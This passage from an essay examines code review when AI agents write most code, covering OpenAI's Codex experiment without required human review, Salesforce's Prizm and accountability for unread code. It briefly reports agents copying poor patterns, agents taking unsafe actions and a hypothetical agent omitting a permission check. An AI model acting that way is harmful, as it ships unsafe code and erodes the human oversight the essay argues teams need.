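Neither offers measurements comparing review with pairing or design sessions. The evidence suggests that review was never a very good way to spread architectural knowledge. Before agents, reviewers often said nothing about a change's architectural effect, and Zhong and colleagues found that people ask about the reasons for a change about half as often when an agent wrote it. But Houck's fear is realistic too. A busy team might well drop mandatory reviews, which it can do in a day, without starting to pair, which takes up two people's time every day. He notes that RADAR's own developers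 acknowledge that knowledge transfer could suffer as automation expands.

Laycock's exceptions work only if somebody recognizes that a change falls under one. Nobody in the shop would have thought of a spreadsheet button as a change at a security boundary. The team could instead have a program request a human reviewer whenever new code reads customers' orders. If six of the forty features read orders, a person would review those six changes, including the spreadsheet button.

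People can also approve a plan as carelessly as they approve a diff. In a talk about his team's work at OpenAI, Lopopolo warned that approving a plan without reading it can lock an agent into bad instructions. He recommended that a person carefully review any plan that will govern the work.

He also questions whether the discussion should come first. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), he finds it easier to have agents write the code, let the team argue about the result, and write the specification afterwards. This makes sense when code takes so little effort to produce that the team can throw it away. In the shop, trying a working export might have prompted someone to ask who else could download the file, although a team may be reluctant to question something that already works.

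In another essay, Thoughtworks suggests that teams periodically read parts of the agent-written code together, to understand the system rather than to find bugs. This would also help people who missed the design session. Thoughtworks assumes that a thorough review of 500 lines takes thirty minutes. That is at least twice the speed SmartBear recommends, so reading time is probably even scarcer than Thoughtworks supposes.

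### Show reviewers what a change is for

Salesforce kept human review but changed what reviewers see. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the company's code volume rose by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews took longer each quarter, but the time people spent on the largest pull requests leveled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer engaging with these changes. That is plausible, since reading 1,000 lines at 400 lines an hour takes two and a half hours, but large changes may also contain more repetitive code that people can safely skim.

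They blame the file-by-file diff. One feature may involve business logic, settings, tests and pages for users, and a reviewer who goes through these files in order has to work out what the author was trying to do. Salesforce's replacement, Prizm, groups the pieces by purpose:

1. It divides the change into pieces without cutting through functions or modules.
2. It sorts the pieces into broad groups, such as "refactoring the login".
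3. It merges groups that depend on each other, share files or concern the same idea.
4. It adds relevant background from work items, earlier pull requests and past defects, and flags possible risks by file and line.

The analysis takes up to five minutes for a large change and runs in the background. A person still decides whether to approve.

Prizm's grouping could help with changes that a team can't easily split. But Appajodu and Boyapati give no figures for faults found or time saved, and the grouping is a model's interpretation, which could be wrong. If an agent altered a permission check during a refactoring and Prizm filed the change under "refactoring", a hurried reviewer could skip it.

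### OpenAI's experiment without required review

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that people would write none of the code. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex agents. After five months, the repository had about a million lines of code, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand.

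These figures imply an average of at least 667 lines per pull request. Each engineer was merging 3.5 pull requests a day, so reading that much code at 400 lines an hour would have taken each of them nearly six hours a day. The team made human review optional. An agent checks its own change, other agents comment on it, and the first agent revises it until the others request no more changes. Few checks can block a merge, because Lopopolo thinks waiting would slow the team more than correcting mistakes later. He says having so few blocking checks would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code.

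The agents also copied poor patterns, so for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up. They then wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones, and not guessing at the structure of incoming data. Background agents now regularly look for code that breaks these principles, grade each part of the codebase and propose small fixes.

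Lopopolo says a person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer covers about seven lines in a minute, so people are mostly trusting the process.

The team also turns incidents into rules. In an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo gave the example of an alert caused by a missing timeout (a limit on how long a program waits for a reply). He asks the agent to add the timeout and to update the team's reliability guide to require one for every network call. The interviewer objected that a permanent rule might later need exceptions. Lopopolo replied that the agents' instructions allow them to push back.

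### Do people read the code before it merges?

Lopopolo describes some human review in OpenAI's experiment, although it has become known for having none and the podcast's subtitle claims "0% human review". In February he wrote that people may review pull requests but don't have to. In the interview, published in April, he said that most human review now happens after the merge, when he looks at a sample of the code to see where the agents are struggling.

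Some changes go to a person for a quick yes or no before they merge. Lopopolo described glancing at a diff and approving it. If the person says no, the system deletes the work and an agent starts again. A person must also approve a basic test of the app before each release. So nobody has to read a change before it merges, and few seem to get a careful human reading by then.

The team's follow-up post, *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), describes Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task, after which "humans review the results" (English version, quoted by OODA Loop). The agents also attach videos of the working feature to their pull requests, so this review doesn't necessarily involve reading code.

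### What has happened since

The pace of merging has kept rising. Lopopolo told Latent Space that each engineer was merging five to ten pull requests a day by January. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* reports a 500% increase in merged pull requests on some OpenAI teams within three weeks of adopting Symphony. In June, Tessl reported a rise from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week. The 3.5 must be a daily figure, since even seven engineers at 3.5 a week would have merged only about 540 pull requests in five months. If 70 a week is right and the changes are as long as before, each engineer would need more than 23 hours every workday to read them.

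People's understanding of the code has suffered. Lopopolo said he had often lost track of its state. A teammate once replaced the tool that agents used to operate the app, and Lopopolo went on using the codebase without noticing. The team holds a 45-minute meeting every day, largely to keep everyone informed. It also divided the code into about 500 packages, far more than seven people would normally need, so that engineers and their agents would not interfere with each other's work.

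The engineers still do some of the architectural work. Lopopolo said he intervenes most in the hardest restructurings and wants to spend his time on those where nobody yet knows what the interfaces should look like.

Lopopolo himself was unsure whether the architecture would stay coherent over years. The later reports can't answer that question, because the code was less than a year old in June and none of them measures its structure. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) covers a different OpenAI team, which built ChatGPT's advertising product without human-written code. That team reviewed pull requests in batches and still lists "slop" and unsafe actions by agents among its problems.

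In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, Böckeler (2026) points out that OpenAI sells the agent and so has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. She also found too little in OpenAI's February post about checking that the product works. The post describes agents launching the app and recording videos of their fixes, but it gives no count of defects.

Other teams may not be able to copy these conditions. Lopopolo's engineers have no internal limit on their use of the models. He recommends using a billion tokens a day, which Latent Space estimates would cost $2,000 to $3,000 a day. His team also started from nothing, so they never had to fit agents into an old codebase. They were building a desktop app in internal testing, not a service that has to stay up around the clock.

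Practice outside OpenAI varies. According to *The Emerging "Harness Engineering" Playbook*, Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, says he ships code he doesn't read, though he keeps control of the architecture. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce over a thousand merged pull requests a week, and each one is submitted for human review.

### What each approach would have caught in the shop

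With a person reading every change, the team would probably catch the export only if its reviewer knew the dependency rule. The codebase would probably still have its four error styles, because reviewers would still see one change at a time.

Laycock's approach gives the team a better chance with the export. Before any code exists, the owner asks for a way to download orders, and somebody asks who may use it. "Only staff" becomes a requirement, and the team adds a test that signs in as a customer and checks that the download is refused. The agent might still query the data layer directly, but it couldn't leave out the permission check without failing the test. Forty design discussions could still miss the error styles, because handling a database outage isn't part of any one feature. The team would be more likely to notice them in the group reading that Thoughtworks suggests, if it read several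 features in one sitting.

Prizm would put the export's button and its database query side by side under a heading such as "download orders". That would make the missing step easier to notice, especially if Prizm also flagged customer data as a risk. The error styles came in separate pull requests, so a reviewer would see the inconsistency only if Prizm included the earlier features as background.

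OpenAI's approach would have blocked the export automatically if the shop had turned its dependency rule into a check. Without that check, the shop would rely on its AI reviewers and on people sampling merged code. Someone who sampled ten of the forty changes would have a 25% chance of seeing the export and a 26% chance of seeing at least two of the error styles.

Finding the export after the merge could also be too late, because nobody can take back orders that a stranger has already downloaded. An awkward function is different, since a developer can correct it at any time. OpenAI's team has a human check between the merge and the release, but a shop that put every merged change online immediately would have no such check.

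OpenAI's approach may well be the best of the four for the error styles, because somebody has to notice the inconsistency only once. The team then writes a principle about database failures, and background agents find the remaining cases and watch for new ones.

### Who answers for a design no person has examined?

Lattner, who reviewed the agent-written C compiler, holds that engineers are as responsible for AI-written work as for their own. At an event in December 2025, a speaker from OpenAI described "keeping humans responsible for every line that ships". Two months later, Lopopolo described a million lines of code that nobody had been required to read. These positions are compatible only if people can be responsible for code they haven't read.

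In one sense, people can be accountable for code they haven't read. If a shop's export feature leaks orders, the shop has to answer to its customers, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Managers have long answered for work they never saw, and Lopopolo compares himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organization, who can't inspect every pull request. But that lead can ask the engineer who wrote a component why it works as it does, while an agent can't supply reasons that nobody recorded.

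Holding someone responsible for every line can also become a formality. A developer who approves fourteen changes a day after spending a minute on each hasn't usefully examined them. Her approval lets the company assign blame, but it doesn't make the code safer. Houck reports that developers don't want AI to take final accountability. If developers are to keep it, they need enough time to understand each change, or the authority to refuse changes they haven't had time to understand.

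Lattner's rule is easier to follow if each person is responsible for certain decisions instead of certain lines of code. One person at the shop could be responsible for deciding who may see orders, and another for deciding which parts of the code may depend on which others. The first person wouldn't need to read the gift card code, but she would need a reliable way to find out whenever new code reads an order. She would also record what she had and hadn't examined.

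Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, similarly thinks that once people agree on what a component does and what constraints it must meet, they needn't worry much about its internals (Long 2026, *Codex主管Tibo*). He wants people to discuss intent, preferably before anyone writes code, and to leave checks of correctness and security to AI. OpenAI now runs an automatic security scan on every pull request, and the scan can block a merge. Sottiaux calls the company's models superhuman at code review, but he has a commercial interest in saying so, and someone must still be responsible for the faults they miss.

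Whoever sets the pace should share the responsibility. If the shop's reviewers say they can properly examine ten features a month and the owner insists on releasing forty, she has chosen to accept thirty that nobody has examined. She may have good business reasons, but she should be the one to sign for them. The reviewers should tell her which thirty those are and whether any of them handle customers' orders.
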